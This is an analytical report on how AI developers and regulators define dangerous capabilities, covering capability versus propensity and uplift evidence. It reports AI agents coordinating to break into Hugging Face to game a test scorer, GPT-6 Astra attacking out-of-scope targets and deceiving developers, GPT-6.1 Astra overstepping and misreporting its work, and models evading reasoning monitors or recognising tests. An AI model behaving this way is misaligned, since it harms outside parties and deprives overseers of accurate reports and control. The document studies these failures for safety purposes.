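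The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation, which led OpenAI to cover the subject again in its governance framework of May 2026. The framework's definition includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. However, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", and manipulation is the only risk in the document without described tiers, so it is hard to see what test result would stop a release. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

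Newer evidence suggests that AI systems can be highly persuasive. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more telling because people who say in a survey that they have changed their minds may not act on it. However, the ratio does not show the absolute size of the effect, which could still be small.

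The preprint addresses only some of OpenAI's five criteria. It shows that researchers can measure persuasion against strong human performers, and it supports the view that cheap, expert-level persuasion is new. It does not show that persuasion leads to thousands of deaths, so it would not by itself put persuasion back on OpenAI's list. But it makes the lack of any regular measurement harder to defend. OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category, which does not require a capability to meet the five criteria.

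### Why automated AI research is on the list

OpenAI tracks whether AI can speed up AI research. This injures nobody directly, but OpenAI says it could make AI capabilities advance so rapidly that they would be hard to follow, with potentially severe consequences that are hard to predict. In the most serious case it describes, AI systems do all the research themselves and a generation of progress takes about four weeks. The company's oversight might then be too slow to find and reduce new risks, including risks to human control of the systems.

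Automated research could undermine the testing for every other capability on the list, even if the research had nothing to do with weapons. For example, if a thorough biological assessment takes six weeks and a better model arrives every four weeks, each assessment would describe a model that the company had already replaced.

OpenAI's November 2026 system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more specific dangers. A model working as a researcher could corrupt the work that later decisions rely on by altering test results, generating unsuitable training data or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. This could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but if it survived review it could weaken the safety measures of future models. Research agents might also have opportunities to obtain passwords or model weights. These dangers can arise whenever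 people trust a model with important parts of research, even if the research gets no faster.

The same system card classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI has released externally at its High level for self-improvement, while the related GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach that level. The tests included finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. thezvi doubts that such tests give a very good picture on their own, but thinks they are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally.

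OpenAI tracks AI research capability but excludes persuasion, even though both would cause severe harm only through a long chain of later events. The best defence of this choice is probably that AI research affects the company's ability to manage all its other risks, while persuasion affects it much less. OpenAI also has more control over the events that lead from AI research to harm, since many of them would happen in its own laboratories.

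Listing self-improvement as a dangerous capability has not meant withholding it from release. At the High level, the 2025 framework calls for stronger security controls for self-improvement, while for biology it also calls for safeguards against misuse before external release. This difference fits the threat model fairly well, since the main worries about self-improvement are theft of the model and what it does inside an AI laboratory.

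### The lists side by side

The other developers and the two sets of rules list many of the same capabilities but differ on some of the less central ones. The table compares OpenAI's two documents with Google DeepMind's framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework, the EU code and California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Developers revise these lists often, so each row gives the date of the version it describes.

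| Text | Weapons | Cyber | AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Chemical and biological tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | Tracked | Related abilities under research | Excluded |
| OpenAI, governance framework (May 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Listed | Part of loss of control | Listed, largely exploratory | Listed, no described tiers |
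| Google DeepMind (September 2025, additions April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological | No threshold | Listed | Listed as sabotage | Not listed |
| Meta (February 2025) | Chemical and biological | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI (August 2025) | Chiefly chemical and biological | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
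| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Listed | A possible source of risk | Listed | Listed |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

Every list includes chemical and biological weapons, and nearly all include cyberattacks. The lists differ much more on manipulation and AI research, where the harm is less direct.

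The lists differ partly because the texts list different kinds of things. The Preparedness Framework mostly lists abilities, while the EU code lists four risks and treats abilities as one of their sources. For example, a model would need several abilities to bring about loss of control, one of the four risks, such as deceiving its overseers and acting for long periods without help. The EU code can therefore take a model's ability to do AI research into account without giving it its own category.

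SB 53 works from types of incident. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of several ways:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
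- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers a model that helps a person build a chemical weapon, but apparently not one that helps a person hack a power grid while that person closely directs each step, even if the damage is the same. The OpenAI and EU lists cover cyberattacks whether or not a person directs them this closely.

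A list does not settle every release decision, as Anthropic's row shows. Version 3.0 of its policy has no threshold for cyber abilities, but the company later restricted Mythos largely because of them. A developer can always be more careful than its list requires, but that extra caution depends on its judgement at the time, whereas outsiders can hold it to a published threshold.

### "High-impact capabilities" in EU law

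The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code of practice, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The term therefore describes how advanced a model is, rather than how dangerous. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Companies that provide such models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code lists the risks they should examine.

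A model can meet one description without meeting the other. A general-purpose model could equal the best in the world at translation and mathematics while giving little help with causing severe harm. A specialised biology model could help a skilled laboratory design a dangerous virus and still fall outside the Act's category, because it is not general-purpose. The Act's standard also rises as the most advanced models improve, but a model does not become less useful to someone making a weapon when a better one appears.

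The term can also be criticized as vague. The definition does not specify which abilities to compare, how many leading models to include in the comparison, or how to treat a model that leads in programming but lags in biology. The figure of 10²⁵ operations is precise, but it measures the computing used in training, and developers can get more ability from the same amount of computing as their methods improve.

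The figure is more defensible as a way of deciding which companies must look for dangerous capabilities. A developer can estimate the computing it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. It must then examine the particular risks listed in the code, which it cannot infer from the amount of computing.

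## Capability and propensity

Most entries on these lists describe what a model can do. A developer also needs to know the model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished capability from propensity in 2023 and proposed different tests for each.

To measure capability, testers switch off a model's safeguards and tell it to attempt a harmful task. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI told three OpenAI models to take control of the research systems on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test was somewhat easier than a real attack, because no security team was responding and a mistake in the set-up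 gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But even a perfectly realistic version couldn't have shown whether either Astra model would attack a network without being told to. To measure that propensity, testers have to give a model a legitimate task, leave it an opportunity to misbehave, and count how often it does.

A model can have dangerous capabilities without a propensity to misbehave, and vice versa. Musheno points out in the CSIS paper that an obedient model may help a malicious user, and that a model trying to be helpful may break rules without being able to do much damage.

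| | Rarely causes harm unasked | Often causes harm unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Has a dangerous capability | A biology model that helps a skilled laboratory design a virus but takes no actions of its own | The research model behind most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face |
| Has no dangerous capability | A translation app | A weak office assistant that deletes colleagues' files to free up space |

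### Why developers began with capability

A model does not need harmful tendencies to be misused. An obedient model suits a person who wants to misuse it best, so a tendency to do what the user wants offers no protection. A tendency to refuse harmful requests does help, and Shevlane and colleagues count it as part of alignment, but anyone who has the model's weights can remove that tendency with further training.

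Propensity also varies greatly with the setting. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would break into the infrastructure around its task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% when OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask the user for approval.

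Capability also depends on prompts and tools, but testers can improve these to push a model towards its maximum capability, which limits the harm it can do in any setting. They have no comparable way to find a model's worst propensity, because telling it to misbehave would not show whether it does so without being told. They would have to think of the situation that brings the behaviour out.

One success also proves that a model can do something, but good behaviour in many tests is much weaker evidence that it won't misbehave. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test runs without misbehaving. If the developer then deployed 20,000 copies for one run each, it should expect about 200 of them to misbehave.

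These are good reasons to begin with capability, but developers need to assess propensity too. For a model capable of extreme harm, Shevlane and colleagues asked for both very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment tests, that the model would behave as its developer intended. But most of the thresholds developers later published concern capability.

### The Hugging Face incident

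The July 2026 break-in began with a capability test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, in which a model must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to work through a task over many steps, and intended to keep them isolated from one another.

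Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw did not allow an attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. From 8 July they left one another messages on a shared internal server. About 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted until 13 July. They ran code inside the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

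Both capability and propensity were necessary for this. A weaker model given the same impossible task might have tried to cheat but would probably not have got out of the test environment. An equally capable model that stayed within the limits of its task would have reported that it could not find a solution. No malicious user was involved. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, yet of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined in. METR attributes this to the agents' expectation that the group's research into cheating would be useful and to their general inclination to help other agents.

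OpenAI says that the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag they had not earned. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check. METR's account is more convincing, because agents that could already produce the answer had little reason to steal it. OpenAI had not set up the check, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed without attacking anyone.

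On either account, the agents attacked another company to get a better test score, with no sign that damaging it was a goal. So a harmful propensity can be quite mundane. OpenAI traced this one partly to training. In one earlier exercise, for example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs leading up to the incident.

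There were also warnings. Agents had been leaving messages for one another on the shared server since May. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents doing this during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber tests two days later.

METR's inquiry had significant limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the scope and could redact non-public information. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". They could not run the main model themselves. The inquiry also did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, the most important question when judging the risk of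 severe harm.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the incident to design a propensity test for GPT-6 Astra, which it was preparing to release as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a decoy flag in the infrastructure around each one. Reaching the decoy took effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. OpenAI didn't tell the model that the decoys were off limits, because it wanted to see whether the model would work this out itself.

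According to OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra never did. (The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at its highest reasoning effort.) Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately only 1.3% of the time, so having an easier way to succeed does not explain why it avoided the decoys. Both models ran without cyber safeguards. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys like these, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks.

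On 28 September, AISI published a result that seems to suggest the opposite. In its simulations, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. The targets were outside the scope of the security test AISI had set, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous cyber activity), and no live systems were involved.

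Both results can be true because the two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. With the decoys, a model could cheat on a test, which is close to what OpenAI had penalised in training. In AISI's simulation, it could make progress on a security task by attacking outsiders. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that AISI had given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, and that Astra justified its actions as harmless or not forbidden. Training may well have taught Astra to leave the test equipment alone without teaching it to respect other people's systems in general.

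Permission was also less clear in AISI's simulation. Astra often asked before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who answered "no" might have stopped many of these attacks. But ambiguity can't explain all of them. According to Help Net Security, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet when AISI's instructions limited the test to a list of local systems.

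The two organisations also counted different things. OpenAI counted substantial attempts, while AISI's headline figure is for completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as inclination. Part of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% could therefore reflect Astra's greater ability, but probably not all of it, because AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

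AISI considers the main limitation of its test to be that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. This could have raised the rate if Astra treated the targets as unreal. In OpenAI's test, it could have lowered the rate if Astra recognised the decoys as a trap.

Neither figure estimates how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, where OpenAI's safeguards are supposed to block such behaviour. But AISI's result is more informative, because it shows that the behaviour occurs under some conditions. OpenAI's figure of zero covers two planted services during unusually hard problems, and the company says this is limited evidence about other tasks. Astra did fail some of OpenAI's other tests. When it met a barrier such as an "access denied" error in low-stakes office work, it looked for a way round in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

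Astra behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests but worse in AISI's, so it is hard to say whether Astra is "better aligned" overall, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims. Reducing these results to one score would hide Astra's worse behavior in AISI's tests, which is the most important finding for a model this good at hacking.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its finding, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about the work it had done. OpenAI did not cite a newly crossed capability threshold. Earlier the same month, it had released GPT-6 Astra, which was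 already at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi, Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report is less likely to notice that the model has overstepped.

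Jain says there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", where the model gives up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. OpenAI's earlier report on the July incident described a similar tension, since the persistence that makes an agent useful can also make it keep looking for ways around a restriction. So a developer can't train for maximum persistence and expect the model to stay within bounds.

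Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That is plausible, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. But if that was the reason, the decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model with a dangerous tendency that customers did not notice or mind. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model, which suggests it thinks further training can fix the faults.

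### Capability as the only gate

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without citing a new capability threshold, so thresholds alone would apparently have given it no reason to treat that model differently from GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update. OpenAI released this model even though it had newly reached the High threshold for self-improvement.

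Outsiders cannot easily tell where OpenAI sets its bar for propensity. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had cited a similar fault among its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions may have been milder or rarer than GPT-6.1 Astra's, but Jain had described the bar only as "extremely high", so outsiders have no specific standard to check the November decision against.

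A mandatory test at release, whether of capability or propensity, would not have prevented the July incident either, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI has since added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. For models with Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI also says its safeguards must cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

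Capability still determines how much a given propensity matters. Suppose an older model oversteps in 10% of risky situations and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, and so causes harm 1% of the time. A newer model that oversteps half as often but succeeds nine times in ten would cause harm 4.5% of the time. Astra may be a similar case. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could also take over the Zero Energy network, where Sol failed every time.

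Developers also cannot base release decisions on propensity alone, partly because the evidence for it is getting harder to interpret. METR could investigate the motive for the July attack because the agents had set out their plans in their written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. As evidence about how a model will behave becomes less trustworthy, developers have to base their safeguards more on what the model could do, although that can also be hard to establish if the model deliberately underperforms in tests.

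## Uplift: what the model adds to what people can already do

A developer that bases its safeguards on what a model could do still has to find out how much of that people could already do without it. If a textbook describes a laboratory procedure as well as the model does, the model does little to remove an obstacle. Evaluators use the word uplift for the increase in an actor's chance of success, or the fall in cost, that comes from using the model. They measure it against a baseline of what the same actor could do without the model.

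### Ratios, differences and the number of attempts

An evaluator can state uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If 2% of people succeed at a task without a model and 6% succeed with it, the difference is four percentage points and the ratio is three. Headline writers tend to quote the ratio, but the extra harm depends on the difference. To calculate the difference from the ratio, a reader also needs the baseline, which is the success rate without the model.

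The figures below are invented. In each case, some groups try to start a pandemic over ten years, and each success kills a million people. Expected deaths equal the number of groups times each group's chance of success times a million.

| Case | Groups that try | Chance that each succeeds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard task, no model | 20 | 1 in a million | 20 |
| Very hard task, model triples the chance | 20 | 3 in a million | 60 |
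| Easier task, no model | 20 | 1 in 100 | 200,000 |
| Easier task, model triples the chance | 20 | 3 in 100 | 600,000 |
| Easier task, model triples the number of groups | 60 | 1 in 100 | 600,000 |
| Easier task, model triples both | 60 | 3 in 100 | 1,800,000 |

Tripling the chance of success adds 40 expected deaths in a decade if the baseline chance is one in a million, which is fewer than many ordinary hazards cause. It adds 400,000 if the baseline is one in a hundred.

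The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that leaves each group's chance of success at one in a hundred, but leads three times as many groups to try, does as much damage as one that triples each group's chance. In practice, the additional groups would probably be less able than those that would have tried anyway, so the average chance would fall somewhat.

Experiments mostly miss a model's effect on how many people attempt a task, because the experimenter decides how many take part and usually pays them to try. An experiment could find no uplift for a model whose main effect was to make the task look manageable to people who would otherwise have dropped the idea.

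### Whose uplift, on which task, against which baseline

Uplift also depends on who is using the model. A novice whose chance of success rises from 0.1% to 1% is ten times as likely to succeed but will still almost certainly fail. An expert who starts at 40% can become at most two and a half times as likely to succeed, yet a rise from 40% to 60% would add far more danger per attempt. However, there are many more novices than experts.

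A model can also help a great deal with one step of a task without helping much with the task as a whole. If people write much better plans with a model but still fail in the laboratory as often as before, the model provides large uplift on planning but close to none on making a weapon.

The choice of baseline can change the measured uplift. Suppose that 2% of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, 4% with today's internet and its free chatbots, 5% with the best rival model, and 6% with a new model. The new model's uplift is threefold over the 2021 tools, 1.5-fold over today's internet and chatbots, and 1.2-fold over the rival. All three figures are correct, and a company that wanted to release the model could quote the smallest.

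Some companies have tied their definitions to a fixed date. OpenAI's "net new" criterion refers to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests a later baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons, a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether models help novices do hands-on biology comes from a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most earlier studies tested people on planning or finding information, and the few hands-on ones were very small or short. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

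All participants could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. For the other half, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The trial therefore measured what models add to an internet without AI, which is closer to what an ordinary person had in 2021 than in 2025.

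The tasks modelled reverse genetics, in which a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble two rings of DNA (molecular cloning), and produce virus particles. They also had a preliminary task in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later one in measuring RNA. Staff gave them only safety training and the goal of each task, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The virus was a harmless stand-in. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the virus cannot replicate naturally and that scientists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza.

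The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was how many people completed the core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the difference could easily be chance.

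The other results suggest that models helped. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, all except molecular cloning. The gap was largest in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

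Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. More people in that group also started the tasks, which is weak evidence that models may increase the number of attempts, although everyone in the study had already signed up to try.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The team registered its analysis plan before learning which group each participant was in, and the people who assessed the samples did not know either, so the funding is a fairly minor concern.

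### What the interval rules out

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate by 1.42 on a "typical" reverse-genetics task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

Suppose that 20% of novices would succeed at some task using only the internet. The central estimate implies that 28% would succeed with language models, and the ends of the first interval imply 15% and 52%. The models of mid-2025 are therefore unlikely to have tripled novices' success on a typical task, but they may have doubled it, left it unchanged, or slightly reduced it. Under the statistical model, the probability that language models helped is about 86%.

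This estimate deserves less weight than the main result, because Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. But the main result is also weak evidence. They had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with so few finishers would have detected it only about 36% of the time, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that models made no difference.

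The interval also covers only the uncertainty within the trial, not how a real attempt would differ from it. A real attacker would have to buy materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, none of which the trial included. But a real attacker might have more than 156 hours, more practice with chatbots, or some training in biology. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

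Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026, or one with experts. A developer that cites this trial to support releasing a new model therefore assumes that the new model helps novices about as much as the old ones did.

### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

Studies of written work find much larger effects. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with access to the most capable models as for people with only the internet. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

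Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but the 4.7 figure compares odds, which are successes divided by failures, not likelihoods. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% with models, or 3.4 times the likelihood. If 50% had succeeded, it would mean about 82%, or 1.6 times the likelihood. UK AISI gives the odds ratio but not the success rates, so readers can't calculate how much more likely success was with models.

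UK AISI scores the feasibility of protocols on a ten-point scale, on which any protocol below five lacks at least one essential component. It checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory, which is a good way to validate the scale but doesn't show that the people who wrote the protocols could have carried them out.

The largest recent study of computer-based tasks reached a similar conclusion. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Four of the sets also had results for experts with only the internet, and the novices with models outperformed these experts on three.

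One reason for the gap between writing and laboratory work is that the model can do most of a written test itself, and the novice can hand in its answer. Zhang found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices seem to have lowered the scores. In a laboratory, the novice has to do the physical work and may misunderstand the model's advice.

A novice also can't easily tell when the model is wrong. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, so results from novices may not apply to trained people. A written protocol can also pass with some errors, while the cloning task required a final sequence that matched the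 target almost exactly.

Tacit knowledge is the usual explanation for the gap, but it can't fully explain it. The term means skills that people learn by watching and practising and that are hard to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which gives this explanation some support. But cell culture was supposed to depend most on tacit knowledge, and it was the task where novices did far better than expected and where models seemed to help most. Cloning went badly partly because of the analysis of DNA sequences, which is computer work. Models that are better at analysing sequences could close that part of the gap, even if no one finds a better way to teach hand skills.

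UK AISI also says that, in its own unpublished laboratory studies, novices with a language model can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between model use and success in cell culture and didn't find a clear one. UK AISI gives no numbers or comparison group, and persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often, so for now its statement is weaker evidence than the trial.

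Anyone deciding whether to release a model should therefore be wary of both headline figures. The fourfold results show that models have made planning much easier, but the laboratory result suggests that most novices in mid-2025 were stopped by something other than planning.

### The marginal-risk argument

All of these studies compare having a model with having none. But by the time a developer decides on a release, people may already have access to other models that are nearly as good. Many developers argue that marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what exists without it, is the right thing to look at.

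The argument for judging a model by its uplift is fairly strong. Withholding a model deprives scientists, security teams and ordinary customers of its benefits, which is justified only if doing so prevents some harm. If a criminal can already download a model that is just as useful for the same crime, withholding a second one prevents very little, however dangerous its abilities look on their own.

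An existing alternative reduces a model's uplift only if the same people can get the same help from it. An unguarded model still adds uplift over a rival's hosted model with identical test scores if the hosted model refuses questions about weapons and its owner bans people who keep asking. The uplift from an unguarded model therefore depends heavily on how soon open-weight models catch up with the best hosted ones.

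The main objection is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose a company ignores any increase in risk of less than a quarter, and each new model raises a novice's chance of success by a fifth over the previous one. Every release would pass the company's test, but after ten releases a chance that started at 1% would have reached 6.2%.

The test also allows larger absolute increases in risk as the baseline rises. With 20 groups and a million deaths per success, as in the earlier table, the first of these releases adds 40,000 expected deaths and the tenth adds about 206,000. The company would treat both increases as insignificant because each is 20% of the baseline at the time.

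This problem is worse when there are several developers. If each counts the others' latest models as part of the baseline, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little, and nobody is responsible for the total uplift.

This doesn't make any single decision wrong for a company that can't influence the others, which should care about the difference its own choice makes. If the company had withheld its tenth model, the chance would still have been 5.2%, and if rivals were about to release similar models anyway, even the small benefit of withholding it would soon have disappeared. But a government, or a group of companies able to act together, can affect all ten releases and so should look at the total. A company can also influence its rivals, for example by setting a precedent or giving them a new model to keep up with, and a marginal-risk analysis that treats rivals' behaviour as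 fixed will miss this.

A fixed baseline, such as 2021 or 2023, solves the measurement problem because it shows how far the total has risen. But it will get harder to use. Hong and colleagues had to block AI on every device and network in the trial, and four people in the internet-only group still reported using AI tools occasionally. In a few years it may be difficult to find students who learned to study without AI. A fixed baseline also doesn't settle what one company should do when its rivals have already raised the risk.

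### What OpenAI and Meta allow when rivals have similar models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

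These conditions are better than nothing, because outsiders would learn from the public announcement that OpenAI had used the clause, and the last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. But the condition about overall risk is a marginal-risk test, which gets easier to pass the more damage the rival has already done. If every company had the same clause, a single careless developer could allow all the others to be only slightly more careful than it is.

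An open-weight release might have this effect permanently, since one open-weight model at the High level could give OpenAI grounds to relax its safeguards for as long as people kept copies. OpenAI might still decide that its safeguards prevented harm because its own hosted model was better or easier to use. The clause leaves that to OpenAI's judgement, and the current rewrite of the framework may remove the clause.

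Meta's February 2025 framework considers comparable models earlier, when the company judges how dangerous its own model is. Its strictest threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, a model can't meet that threshold if another company has already released an equally capable one. The threshold would then stop the first developer to reach a dangerous level, but not a second developer with an equally dangerous model.

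OpenAI's approach seems better in this respect. Under its clause, a rival's release can change what OpenAI does about a dangerous model, but the model still counts as dangerous. Under a uniqueness test, a rival's release can lead the company to stop recording a danger that still exists.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

In 2026 Anthropic applied the same reasoning to a more basic commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. The commitment did not depend on what other companies were doing.

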